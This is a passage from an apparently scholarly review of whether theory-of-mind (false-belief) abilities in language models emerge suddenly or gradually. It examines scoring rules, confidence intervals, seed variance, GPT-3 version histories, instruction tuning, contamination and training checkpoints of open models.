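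### Thresholds that survive a change of metric

The best-known experimental reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du, Zeng and colleagues. They argue that size is a poor guide to how much a model has learned, because a small model trained on a lot of text can outperform a larger one trained on less. So they compared models by the loss reached in training. They trained more than 30 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of tasks.

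Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, which included reading comprehension and common-sense questions, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, with one of each in English and one in Chinese. On these, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

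Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for the two exam collections with continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the right option also stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but this gives little support to Schaeffer and colleagues, because the models had only become less confident in wrong answers. Before the threshold, their scores were no better than 0.75 (lower is better), which a model can get by giving each of the four options a probability of 25%.

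The same thing could happen on a false-belief task. Suppose a model at first strongly favors the object's real location and later becomes indifferent between the two places. Its log-odds on the false-belief story rise smoothly towards zero, although it may still not be taking into account what the character saw. A continuous measure therefore needs true-belief controls as much as a pass mark does. If the model is only becoming indifferent, its log-odds on the controls will also move towards zero, and no gap will open between the two versions of the story.

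The thresholds that Du and colleagues found also don't show an ability arriving all at once, because performance climbed gradually once loss fell below 2.2. Still, someone who had seen only the flat part of the curve could not have predicted the climb, so the result supports the claim that some abilities are unpredictable. Du and colleagues didn't test false-belief stories. Performance on those might show a threshold, as it did on the exam questions, or improve smoothly, as it did on reading comprehension.

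A metric may also hide an abrupt change. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports that the vocabulary of a tiny model trained on Shakespeare reorganized at a point where its loss curve showed nothing unusual.

### Which score should count?

Another reply is that the mathematics is correct but the strict score is not misleading. Someone who can predict a character's behavior only when the story is phrased in a certain way arguably does not have theory of mind. On this view, having theory of mind means passing every variant, so a sharp rise in the strict score is a sharp rise in theory of mind.

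Kosinski defends the rule on more practical grounds. A superficial pattern in the text might lead a model to the right answers in one false-belief story, but it is less likely to do so in three true-belief versions that differ by only a few words and in the mirrored versions of all four. Pang and colleagues also want more ways to rule out simple explanations, and point to research on animals and children, where psychologists combine several kinds of evidence.

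On the sixteen-question test, a model that always names the real state of affairs correctly answers all eight factual questions and the six belief questions in the true-belief controls. It scores 14 out of 16, or 87.5%, without ever recognizing a false belief. A second model that tracks beliefs but errs at random on one question in twenty averages 95%. Their scores are similar, but under the all-or-nothing rule the first model passes no tasks and the second passes 44%.

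But the rule is a poor guide to how an ability develops. If the second model's rate of slips fell from one in twenty to one in a hundred, its pass rate would nearly double, from 44% to 85%. The model would have become more reliable at something it could already do, but someone who saw only the pass rates might conclude that it had acquired a new ability.

A sudden rise in passes can sometimes be more than an artifact, even if every component improved smoothly. To predict where John will look for his cat, a model has to track both the cat and who was in the room when it moved, then connect the two. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis from Eric Michaud and others that networks learn many small, separate skills, and that larger networks learn more of them. A task that needs several of these skills would then become solvable only when the last one was in place, which would be a real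 change in what the model can do for its users.

Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric arguably depends on what people value. Someone who needs every answer in a chain to be right has good reason to care about the strict score. But the dispute about Kosinski's results is over whether something changed abruptly inside the models, and a score that requires all sixteen answers to be right is badly suited to that question.

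A simpler rule would keep most of the protection against shortcuts. A researcher could pair the belief question in each false-belief story with the belief question in a control story where the character sees the change, and give credit only when the model gets both right. A model that always names the real location would fail every pair, as would one that always treats the character as mistaken. If a model's accuracy on single questions rose from 95% to 99%, its score would rise from about 90% to 98% when scored by pairs, compared with 44% to 85% when scored by whole tasks.

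## Are there enough models and test items to tell a jump from a slope?

Kosinski's February 2023 series has nine models and 40 stories, which is enough to show that the later GPT models did better than the earlier ones, but too few to show what kind of curve connects their scores. A different scoring rule would not solve this, because it would move the points on his chart up or down without adding more.

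### Nine models, two groups of sizes

The five smallest models that Kosinski tested ranged from GPT-1, with 117 million parameters, to a GPT-3 model with an estimated 6.7 billion, and they solved almost none of the tasks. The other four, BLOOM and the three davinci models, all had about 175 billion. He tested nothing in between, which left a 26-fold gap in size. On a logarithmic scale, the usual one for model size, that gap covers nearly half the range of the series.

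Scores rose from about zero to about 30% somewhere in the gap, and several curves fit that rise. The score could have jumped at any size between the two groups. It could have followed an S-curve, rising slowly, then fast, then slowly again. Or it could have left zero at 6.7 billion parameters and climbed in a straight line, by about 21 points for each tenfold increase in size. For a model with 34 billion parameters, halfway across the gap on a logarithmic scale, the line predicts 15%, and the jump predicts either 0% or 30%, depending on where it falls. An S-curve could give almost any value between 0% and 30%.

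GPT-2 and GPT-3 were also each larger and newer than the model before, so a trend across the generations could reflect size or anything else developers had improved in the meantime.

The three davinci models are estimated to be the same size, which makes them useful to compare, but how steadily their scores rose depends on an uncertain date. Kosinski dated text-davinci-001 to 2020, text-davinci-002 to January 2022 and text-davinci-003 to November 2022. If text-davinci-001 dates from mid-2020, scores rose by a little over two points a month in both intervals, which is almost a straight line. But 2020 is the date of the original GPT-3, and text-davinci-001 must be newer because OpenAI made it by training GPT-3 further on human instructions. If it came out in mid-2021, scores rose three times as fast in the first interval as in the second.

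### How precisely can 40 stories measure a score?

The 40 stories are a sample of the many that Kosinski's assistants could have written, and a model would probably have scored somewhat differently on another 40. Researchers usually express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the proportion of stories passed and n is the number of stories. For text-davinci-003, which passed 37 of 40, the formula gives an interval from 84% to 101%. For the 20 unexpected-transfer stories, all of which it passed, the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as though 20 stories had removed all doubt.

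The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of large samples approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked how well it works on small tests by simulating 80,000 of them with known true accuracies. Even with 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

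[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Wilson interval always stays between 0% and 100%, and it doesn't shrink to nothing when a model passes every story or none.

Both formulas assume that the stories are independent, but half of Kosinski's stories follow one plot and half follow another. A model that does well on one story about a mislabeled container will probably do well on the next. Bowyer and colleagues discuss the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. In their simulations of small tests, even a standard correction for such clusters left the intervals unreliable.

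If m stories share a plot and their results have a correlation of ρ, then n stories carry roughly as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 20 stories per plot and a correlation of only 0.05, Kosinski's 40 stories would carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. The real correlation is unknown, so the last column of the table below is an illustration.

| Model | Stories passed | 95% Wilson interval | Interval if the 40 stories are worth 20 |
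|---|---|---|---|
| A small model that passed none | 0 | 0–9% | 0–16% |
| text-davinci-001 | about 12 | 18–45% | 15–52% |
| text-davinci-002 | 28 | 55–82% | 48–85% |
| text-davinci-003 | 37 | 80–97% | 73–98% |

The column with narrower intervals is reasonable for predicting how a model would do on more stories with the same two plots. The wider intervals are more appropriate for a claim about false-belief reasoning in general, because the stories use only two plots.

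A model can score zero even if its true pass rate is above zero. With a true pass rate of 5%, it would fail all 40 stories about one time in eight. Under the six-question rule, that pass rate corresponds to 61% accuracy on single questions if errors are independent.

The differences between the small models and text-davinci-001, and between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, are too large for sampling error to explain, even if the stories count as only 20 independent ones. The difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 is less certain. Their intervals overlap slightly, but the difference can still be significant because both models answered the same stories and can be compared story by story. Text-davinci-003 passed nine more stories, which could mean anything from passing nine that text-davinci-002 failed and failing none that it passed, to passing twelve and failing three.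 An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.004 in the first case and 0.035 in the second, so the difference is significant at the usual 5% level either way. It is not significant if the stories count as only 20 and the two scores are compared as independent samples. GPT-4's lead over text-davinci-003 in March 2023, 95% against 90%, amounts to two stories and could easily be chance.

To show a jump, however, one has to show that one step is larger than its neighbors, not just that the models differ. An estimate of the difference between two steps carries the errors of all three scores involved. Scores rose 40 points from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002 and 22.5 points in the next step, a difference of 17.5 points. If the three scores are independent, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 33 points either way. If each later model passed every story that the earlier ones had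 passed, the margin falls to about 24 points, which is still larger than the difference. So these data can't show that progress was faster before text-davinci-002 than after it.

### Forty-one open models

The obvious remedy is to test more models. In 2026, Trott and colleagues repeated their earlier GPT-3 study with 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families, and many fall in or near the gap in Kosinski's series.

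In the GPT-3 study, Trott and colleagues tested several sizes of the model, from about 350 million to about 175 billion parameters, and marked each answer separately. The smallest models did no better than chance. The original davinci model got 60.4% of the items right and text-davinci-002 got 73.4%, a 13-point gain with no known increase in size. Text-davinci-002 had scored slightly higher, 74.5%, when the researchers compared only the probabilities of the two locations.

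The 2026 study used the same 192 passages to test whether each language model's log-odds depended on what the character knew. For each language model, the researchers fitted two statistical models, one with and one without the difference between false-belief and true-belief passages, and checked whether including it improved the fit. The test allowed the effect to vary among the 12 underlying stories, so it did not treat the 192 passages as independent. The researchers also corrected for running the test 41 times.

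Fourteen of the 41 models (34%) showed statistically significant sensitivity to what the character knew, and in all of them the log-odds shifted in the right direction. The other 27 may still have some of the ability, because a significance test also imposes a pass/fail cutoff, and a weak effect can fall just short of it. When all 41 models were analyzed together, the character's knowledge had a clear effect.

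Average accuracy was 56.4%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5%. They matched the score of text-davinci-002, which is estimated to be about 13 times as large.

The human average was 82.7% after the researchers excluded 513 of the 1,156 people they recruited for failing questions about where the object was at the start and end of the story. If they had kept everyone who named one of the two locations, human accuracy would have been 73.1%, slightly below the best models. They trust the higher figure more because most of the wrong answers to the checks named neither location, which suggests those people weren't paying attention.

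The average rise of about 8 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points either way. At that rate, the increase from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters in Kosinski's study would add about 11 points. If a model went from 70% to 81% on single questions and its errors were independent, its pass rate under the six-question rule would rise from 12% to 28%. A gentle slope could therefore explain much of the rise to text-davinci-001's 30%, although the two studies used different stories and models. It can't explain the later gains, which came without an increase in estimated size.

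Size, training text and instruction tuning together explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy. OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters did worse than the version with 13 billion. The team also ran seven larger models on a remote service, including Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. All seven were sensitive to what the character knew, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%, and none beat the best 13-billion-parameter model.

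Neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning had a significant effect, but this is weak evidence that they don't matter. The 41 models are effectively a smaller sample, because many are base and tuned versions of the same model, and models from one family tended to give similar answers. The effect of training text may also depend on model size. Rivière and colleagues followed models through training and found that larger models did better only if they had also seen enough text. A regression with separate terms for size and text can miss that pattern.

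The result for instruction tuning also depends on the sample and the method. Trott and colleagues wondered whether unfinished sentences put tuned models at a disadvantage, so they retested those models with questions in a chat format. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the best models did not improve. Kouwenhoven and colleagues, using the same 192 passages and 17 models, did find that post-training helped overall.

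Both teams found that size helps, but they fitted differently shaped curves. Trott and colleagues assumed that each tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of points. Kouwenhoven and colleagues assumed that each additional billion parameters adds the same amount to the log-odds of a correct answer, and estimated that amount at 0.05. At that rate, a model with 50% accuracy would reach 61% by growing from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters, but 99% by growing from 10 billion to 100 billion. On a logarithmic scale of size, the first team's curve is a straight line, while the second's stays nearly flat and then climbs steeply. These percentages aren't forecasts, because the 0.05 figure leaves out how the effect of size varies with the type of story (larger models did better on false-belief passages but worse on true-belief ones). Still, even with 17 or 41 models, the choice of equation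 can determine whether growth looks gradual or sudden.

Trott and colleagues left out the leading closed models, which they think might well do better. Their results can't show whether accuracy kept rising at the same rate up to GPT-4 and its successors or jumped somewhere beyond the open models they tested.

### One training run per size

Adding more models and stories would still not account for chance in training. Developers start a model's parameters at random values and feed it text in a random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so two runs with the same design and data but different seeds produce different models. Large models cost so much to train that developers rarely repeat a run, and each point on Kosinski's chart represents one finished model.

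In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to count from one number to another and to add long numbers, then tested them on longer sequences than they had seen in training. They used 250 seeds per model size for counting and 200 for addition. When they tracked each seed across model sizes, accuracy jumped suddenly for some seeds and followed an almost straight line for others.

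At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, those that learned a method that worked on longer sequences and those that did not. As the addition models got larger, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy mostly rose gradually. But the most common result jumped once success became more likely than failure. A researcher with only one run per size would probably see something like that jump.

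An invented example shows how often this could happen. Suppose that models of five increasing sizes have a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of learning a skill, and that each run either learns it fully or not at all. The average success rate over many runs at each size rises in a straight line. But someone who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump, where every model up to some size fails and every larger one succeeds. The jump could fall between any two neighboring sizes. The chance that at least one model fails after a smaller one has succeeded is 41%, and the chance that all five have the same result is 2%.

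The runs still fell into two clusters when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure based on the loss, so strict scoring alone doesn't explain the clusters. This counts against the view that a smoother metric will always remove a jump. The clustering also undermines the idea that an ability becomes available at the size where someone first observes it. In the addition experiments, some runs succeeded at smaller sizes than the one where most did. If a small model fails, another run of the same design might therefore have succeeded.

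The team found similar clusters in a language model. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5 with 500 million parameters, replaced the final layers of each with different random values, and trained each copy further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, the copies split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. When exam questions made up more than 20%, all the copies scored around 25% or higher. For a model three times as large, 10% was enough for all copies to reach that level. The two groups differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so even a real jump in scores can reflect a simpler skill than the one the test is meant to measure.

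These experiments used small models, and in the language-model test the copies shared most of their earlier training. The experiments don't show that false-belief performance falls into clusters. Testing this would require training models of the same size on the same data with many different seeds, preferably at around 7 to 13 billion parameters, where some open models begin to do better than chance.

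The gradual trend that Trott and colleagues found across the 41 open models doesn't rule out sudden learning within individual models. If each model either learned to track beliefs or didn't, and larger models were more likely to learn, accuracy averaged over many models would still rise smoothly with size.

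## What else changed between the GPT versions?

If text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-003 both had 175 billion parameters, as Kosinski assumed, growth in size can't explain why scores rose from about 30% to 92.5% between them. OpenAI's documentation, some of which it has since taken down, shows that the company changed both the training data and the way it used human feedback, but not which change raised the scores.

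### Were the three models really the same size?

The outside estimate that Kosinski used came from a 2021 blog post by Leo Gao of EleutherAI, an open research group. The post predates text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, so the figure of 175 billion parameters for those two models assumes that "davinci" still meant the largest GPT-3 design.

Prices give some support to that assumption. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retired models, shows that the original davinci and all three text-davinci models cost $20 per million tokens, while the next size down, curie, cost $2. Larger models cost more to run, so a big change in size would probably have changed the price. But a company can set prices as it likes, and the davinci name alone is weak evidence of a model's size. OpenAI's *davinci-002* page describes a later base model that replaced both curie and davinci and cost only $2.

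Kosinski's abstracts use "davinci-002" as short for text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. OpenAI later used the name davinci-002 for a different model with no instruction tuning, so a reader who requested "davinci-002" from OpenAI would have tested the wrong model.

### From davinci to text-davinci-003

OpenAI's web page "Model index for researchers" grouped the family's models by training method and named the base model behind text-davinci-002. OpenAI later removed the page, but parts of it survive in copies, including a Chinese repost on cfanz.cn.

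The original davinci was a base model. OpenAI then trained versions to follow instructions, starting with davinci-instruct-beta, which learned from answers written by people. For text-davinci-001, OpenAI also used answers written by models, but only those that human labelers had scored seven out of seven.

Text-davinci-002 got the same kind of post-training but had a new base model, code-davinci-002, which OpenAI recommended for completing computer code. OpenAI placed text-davinci-002 in a new GPT-3.5 series, trained on "a blend of text and code from before Q4 2021", as quoted in Scrapbox's *GPT 3.5*. (The Chinese repost wrongly gives that quarter as the start of training.) A copy of OpenAI's model list on dao-ai gives a more precise cutoff of June 2021 for the training data of code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

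OpenAI switched to reinforcement learning for text-davinci-003. Labelers compared pairs of answers, and a second model learned to predict their preferences. The language model then learned to write answers that the second model scored highly.

| Model | Base | Post-training | Training data up to | Score, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | is itself a base model | none | no later than 2020 | not tested |
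| text-davinci-001 | presumably davinci | human-written answers and top-rated model answers | not stated | about 30% |
| code-davinci-002 | is itself a base model | none | June 2021 | not tested |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | human-written answers and top-rated model answers | June 2021 | 70% |
| text-davinci-003 | not stated; "an improvement" on text-davinci-002 | reinforcement learning from human comparisons | June 2021 | 92.5% |

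The table is missing important information. OpenAI did not disclose how much text and code it used for the new base, or whether it trained that base from scratch or continued from davinci. OpenAI also did not publish the labelers' answers and ratings for these versions. It warned researchers that it generally used the best data available at the time, so two models with the same training method might have learned from different data.

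People outside OpenAI could easily mistake which model a GPT version was built from. According to OpenAI's index, text-davinci-002 differed from the 2020 davinci in its base model as well as its instruction training. Trott and colleagues described it as a version of the 2020 davinci with extra training on instructions.

### A date that belongs to another model

In his March 2023 abstract, Kosinski calls text-davinci-001 the first version of GPT-3 and dates it to May 2020, but that date fits the original davinci. OpenAI introduced its text-completion service in June 2020, according to its July 2023 notice *GPT-4 API general availability*, so no outsider could have used an instruction-tuned version in May. *The GPT-3 Family*, a commentator's list of old model names, also puts the stamp "2020-05-03" on davinci, not on text-davinci-001. According to The Decoder, OpenAI announced its instruction-following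 models, called InstructGPT, in January 2022, although it had offered a beta version earlier.

Text-davinci-001 therefore came out well after May 2020, possibly as late as January 2022, the date Kosinski gives for text-davinci-002. The May 2020 date makes progress look smoother than it was, because scores then seem to rise at nearly the same pace in the step to text-davinci-002 and in the next one. If text-davinci-001 came out in October 2021, for example, scores rose about six times as fast in the first of those steps as in the second.

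A steeper rise in scores plotted against release date is poor evidence of a sudden gain in ability, because companies choose when to release their models. Release dates don't affect a chart of scores against model size.

More seriously, the chart has no score for the GPT-3 of 2020, which had learned only to predict text. A reader of the March abstract would think this model solved 40% of the tasks, but the score belongs to a version with instruction tuning. BLOOM, a base model of about the same size, solved about 30% in February, so text prediction alone may have been enough to reach that level, though BLOOM had learned from different text than GPT-3.

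Researchers usually cite *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) for results on the earlier GPT-3. Sap and colleagues gave the model two sets of multiple-choice questions. GPT-3 got 55% right on SocialIQa, which asks about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. It got 60% right on ToMi, which uses computer-generated stories in which people move objects between containers, sometimes while another character is away. Both scores were well below those of people, and Sap and colleagues doubted that scale alone would close the gap.

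Kosinski cited Sap and colleagues' paper as evidence that earlier models struggled, but the two studies used different tests. Sap and colleagues later updated their paper to report that GPT-4 also got only about 60% on ToMi's questions about mental states and reality, although it had solved 95% of Kosinski's tasks in March 2023. Part of the seemingly dramatic change between 2022 and 2023 therefore comes from the choice of stories. ToMi's stories are stilted and full of irrelevant sentences, so a model may fail them for reasons unrelated to belief.

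### More text, or more code?

Neither davinci nor code-davinci-002 had any post-training, so comparing them would have shown what the new base model contributed. Kosinski tested neither model. Trott and colleagues did test davinci, but the gain they found from davinci to text-davinci-002 combines the effects of the new base model and instruction tuning.

Even comparing the two base models would not have separated the effect of the text from that of the code, because both changed at once. Code could plausibly have helped, because predicting the next line of a program requires tracking variables whose values change, much as following John's story requires tracking the cat. But if better tracking were the whole explanation, a code-trained model should improve on questions about where the cat is and on true-belief controls, as well as on false beliefs. A direct test would train two models of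 the same size on the same amount of data, one with code and one without, and compare them on all three kinds of question.

Trott and colleagues' 2026 study of 41 open models can't settle this either, because it looked at the amount of training text but not at how much of it was code.

### Does instruction tuning explain the rise?

In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues made the most detailed early comparison of base and instruction-tuned models on theory-of-mind tests. They tested four base models, including davinci and BLOOM, and seven instruction-tuned ones, including text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. They gave the same tests to 37 children aged seven or eight and 36 aged nine or ten, from two schools in the Netherlands.

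The younger children and the models answered first-order false-belief questions, such as where Sally will look for her ball, and second-order questions, about what one character believes about another character's belief. They also read seven "strange stories" involving white lies, sarcasm and the like. They had to explain their answers on both tests, and two experts graded the explanations. The older children took a test with questions such as whether Helen thought that Sam did not believe she knew where a shop was.

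Averaged over all the tests, no base model scored as well as the children. Several of the larger instruction-tuned models did, and GPT-4 scored far higher than the rest. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning rewards a model for cooperating with the person it is talking to, as adults reward children, and that this may help it handle other perspectives.

The base models' false-belief results support that idea less. On first-order questions, three of the four base models, including davinci and BLOOM, scored above the children. But the children averaged only 0.45 out of 1, on a test that required them to read the stories on a screen, type their answers and justify them. Still, the base models were weak mainly on the other tests, some of which had much longer prompts.

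The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of instruction tuning from other differences between the models. The study included no base version of GPT-4. It tested Falcon, an open model with 7 billion parameters, both with and without instruction tuning, and the tuned version failed every second-order question. A result from one small model is limited evidence, but it shows why matched pairs are needed. The ideal test would compare the same model before and after instruction tuning, using the same questions in more than one format, as researchers have since done with OLMo 2.

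Prompt format matters because two studies got very different results from text-davinci-003. It did very well on Kosinski's tasks, but van Duijn and colleagues found that it did badly on their false-belief questions, where larger models otherwise tended to do better than smaller ones. They think this was probably because Kosinski gave the model sentences to complete, while they asked open questions. Their test used only a few stories and included the explanations in the score, so the two results are not directly comparable. But a rise measured with one kind of prompt may partly reflect how well each version handled that kind of prompt.

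Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2023) argued more broadly, in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, that supposed emergent abilities come from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's parameters. The researchers ran more than 1,000 experiments on 22 tasks, using 18 models with 60 million to 175 billion parameters. When they removed the help of examples and instruction tuning, they found no evidence that reasoning abilities had emerged. In their view, instruction tuning lets a model use in-context learning even when the prompt contains no examples.

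Kosinski's prompts contained no examples, so only this last part of the theory is relevant to his results. It would explain a rise between a base model and its tuned version. But text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 both had instruction tuning, so it would explain the rise between them only if the tuning worked better on the new base. It also does not easily explain why davinci, which had no instruction tuning, did somewhat better than guessing on Trott and colleagues' items.

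A more general objection is that models acquire in-context learning itself without explicit training, and Berti and colleagues describe it as dependent on scale. Lu and colleagues may have traced many apparent abilities to in-context learning, but it would still need an explanation.

### What did human preferences add?

Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are the closest thing in the series to a controlled comparison. Their training data ended on the same date, and OpenAI described them as similar in capability, with the first trained by supervised learning and the second by reinforcement learning. Even in this comparison, sampling error might explain the difference in their February scores.

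Text-davinci-002 had already learned from answers that labelers rated highly, so this is not a comparison of models with and without human feedback. Trott and colleagues excluded models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback because they wanted to study what a model can learn from the statistics of language alone, but their main model had also learned from human ratings, through a simpler method. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, a researcher would need to train copies of one base model, each with a different method, on the same human judgements.

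In *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*, Moghaddam and Honey (2023) tested text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on theory-of-mind questions with several kinds of prompt. With a plain question, GPT-4 did best, at nearly 80%, compared with 87% for people. When the prompt also included two worked examples with the reasoning written out and an instruction to think step by step, all three models trained with reinforcement learning rose above 80%, and GPT-4 reached 100%. Text-davinci-002, the only model trained without reinforcement learning, did not benefit.

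Reinforcement learning may have improved the models' use of help in the prompt rather than their grasp of belief. However, only one of the four models lacked this training, so any other difference between that model and the rest could be responsible. The worked examples also showed the models how to solve this kind of problem, and a model could imitate the pattern without understanding it. Developers have since built part of the method into newer "reasoning models", which learn through reinforcement learning to work through problems in several steps (surveyed by Berti and colleagues). A failure with a plain prompt in 2023 is therefore weak evidence about what the same model could have done with more room to reason.

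### Had the models seen the stories before?

Published false-belief tests are common on the internet and in psychology textbooks, so a model may have memorized their wording. *Understanding Large Language Models* raises this problem for a 2024 study in which GPT-4 matched or beat people on a collection of existing tests, which were probably in its training data. Kosinski's new stories avoided this problem but kept the classic plots. A model could still have learned from other examples that a character who leaves the room will look for an object where it was before they left.

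Van Duijn and colleagues tried to measure the effect of familiarity by varying how far each story departed from the original. Some versions changed only names and objects, while others had a completely new scenario. They placed Kosinski's stories in the first group. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 fell well below the children's level only on second-order questions in completely new scenarios. This suggests some dependence on familiar material, although new stories can also be harder.

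If OpenAI's list is right, the main training data for both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 ended in June 2021, so text that appeared on the web after that month can't explain the difference between them. Post-training data still could. OpenAI acknowledged that its customers, labelers and researchers had influenced the training of InstructGPT, which used prompts that customers had submitted. Psychologists who tried false-belief stories on earlier versions may therefore have supplied practice questions for later ones. There is no evidence that this happened, or that labelers wrote such stories on purpose.

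OpenAI could check by searching its training data for false-belief stories, including ones with new names and objects. The best experiment would be to remove those stories, train the model again, and see whether its score falls. The size of the fall would suggest how much the score depended on practice with similar stories and how much on something more general learned from ordinary writing. Outsiders can do this only with models whose training text is public.

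### Models that nobody can test again

In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down davinci, all three text-davinci models and the smaller GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024. OpenAI had given users of code-davinci-002 three days' notice in March 2023, but its list of retirements also gives the January 2024 date for that model. Microsoft, which offered OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, retired the original GPT-3 models there on 14 June 2024.

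From the shutdown date, OpenAI automatically sent requests for "davinci" to the new davinci-002, so an old research script could run without an error but return answers from a different model. For text-davinci-003, developers had to switch manually to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI said it had "trained similarly". The Decoder noted that OpenAI gave no details or benchmark results for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. OpenAI later scheduled both replacements for shutdown on 28 September 2026.

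OpenAI also shut down the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026 and scheduled the June 2023 version to be shut down on 23 October 2026.

The move to newer models also made testing harder for a while. OpenAI steered developers toward its chat service, which in July 2023 did not yet provide the probabilities of the words a model produced. Researchers need those probabilities to calculate log-odds.

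Anyone can still rescore the answers that Kosinski saved, but nobody outside OpenAI can put new questions to the retired GPT-3 models. Outside researchers therefore can't give text-davinci-001 the true-belief controls or test code-davinci-002 on the 40 stories. They can still download GPT-2 and BLOOM, so they can replicate the low end of the curve but not the steep part. OpenAI sometimes arranges continued access to a retired model for customers who pay for dedicated capacity. If it has kept the old GPT-3 models, it could still run the missing comparisons itself.

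## When does false-belief performance appear in models whose training is public?

Outside researchers can download checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia and read their training text, which they cannot do with the retired GPT-3 models. Two 2026 studies used these checkpoints to track false-belief performance during training. Both found that it appeared later than simpler skills. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model also got worse at some true-belief controls as it got better at false-belief stories.

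### What checkpoints hold constant

Two checkpoints from the first stage of OLMo 2's training differ far less than two GPT versions do. They have the same architecture and number of parameters, and their training text comes from the same published collection. The developers state how much of that text each checkpoint was trained on. Neither has had any post-training, so a difference in score must come from further training on text. Later checkpoints show what each stage of post-training adds.

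The checkpoints for each model size come from one pre-training run, so a sudden change in that run might not recur with another seed.

Public training text also lets researchers check whether a model has seen the test. Both teams used the 192 passages that Trott and colleagues wrote in 2022, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched for them in the training data for OLMo 2 and other open models. They searched the index of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known links to the passages and found seven hits, but the crawler had saved only the pages' basic text, without the passages. They also searched about 437,000 examples from OLMo 2's post-training data and found no exact match.

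OLMo 2 therefore probably did not memorize these passages. But the team did not search the full pre-training text. For example, they ruled out academic papers as an unlikely source, although a paper about the test may well print a sample passage. They also looked only for exact copies, so OLMo 2 could have learned from other stories with the same plot.

### Size and text together

Rivière and colleagues tested Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, and the OLMo 2 models on 3.9 to 5 trillion in their first stage alone.

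Every Pythia model scored at about chance, regardless of size. So did the smallest OLMo 2 model, although it was trained on more than ten times as much text. Only the two larger OLMo 2 models improved, toward the end of the first stage of training. Performance seems to improve only when a model is both large enough and trained on enough text.

A model that scores at chance overall may not be guessing. Averaged over its checkpoints, the largest Pythia model got 34% of the false-belief passages right and 64% of the true-belief ones, because it tended to favor the object's real location.

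Pythia and OLMo 2 also differ in design and in the kind of text they were trained on, so comparing the two families has some of the same problems as comparing GPT versions. Changes within OLMo 2 during training are better evidence. When the 13-billion-parameter model had trained on as much text as Pythia did in total, it was only 6% of the way through its first training stage, and its main improvement came much later. Pythia might also have improved with more training.

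Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared false-belief performance with grammar, which they measured using BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable. OLMo 2 scored above 80% on BLiMP after 0.05% of its training tokens, but needed 12.5% of them to beat chance on the false-belief test. The paper describes this as "about 25 times longer", but the percentages imply 250 times. Its appendix gives 25 billion tokens for grammar and at least 300 billion for the false-belief test, which is at least 12 times as many. The 0.05% may be a misprint for 0.5%, which would fit the "25 times" and the 25 billion tokens. On any of these figures, grammar came long before false-belief performance.

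The choice of scale partly explains why Rivière and colleagues describe a late improvement when a model can beat chance after an eighth of its training. They spaced their checkpoints logarithmically, and on a logarithmic scale from 1 billion to 3.9 trillion tokens, the 12.5% mark lies three-quarters of the way along. A model can also beat chance on the whole test while doing poorly on the false-belief passages. At the end of pre-training, the OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters did so with 84% on the true-belief passages and only 30% on the false-belief ones.

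### Locations before beliefs

A model that can't identify where the object is has little basis for predicting where someone thinks it is. Rivière and colleagues therefore also tested the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on the facts of each story. They ended each passage with an unfinished sentence about where the object was at the start, where it was at the end, who put it in its original location, or who moved it.

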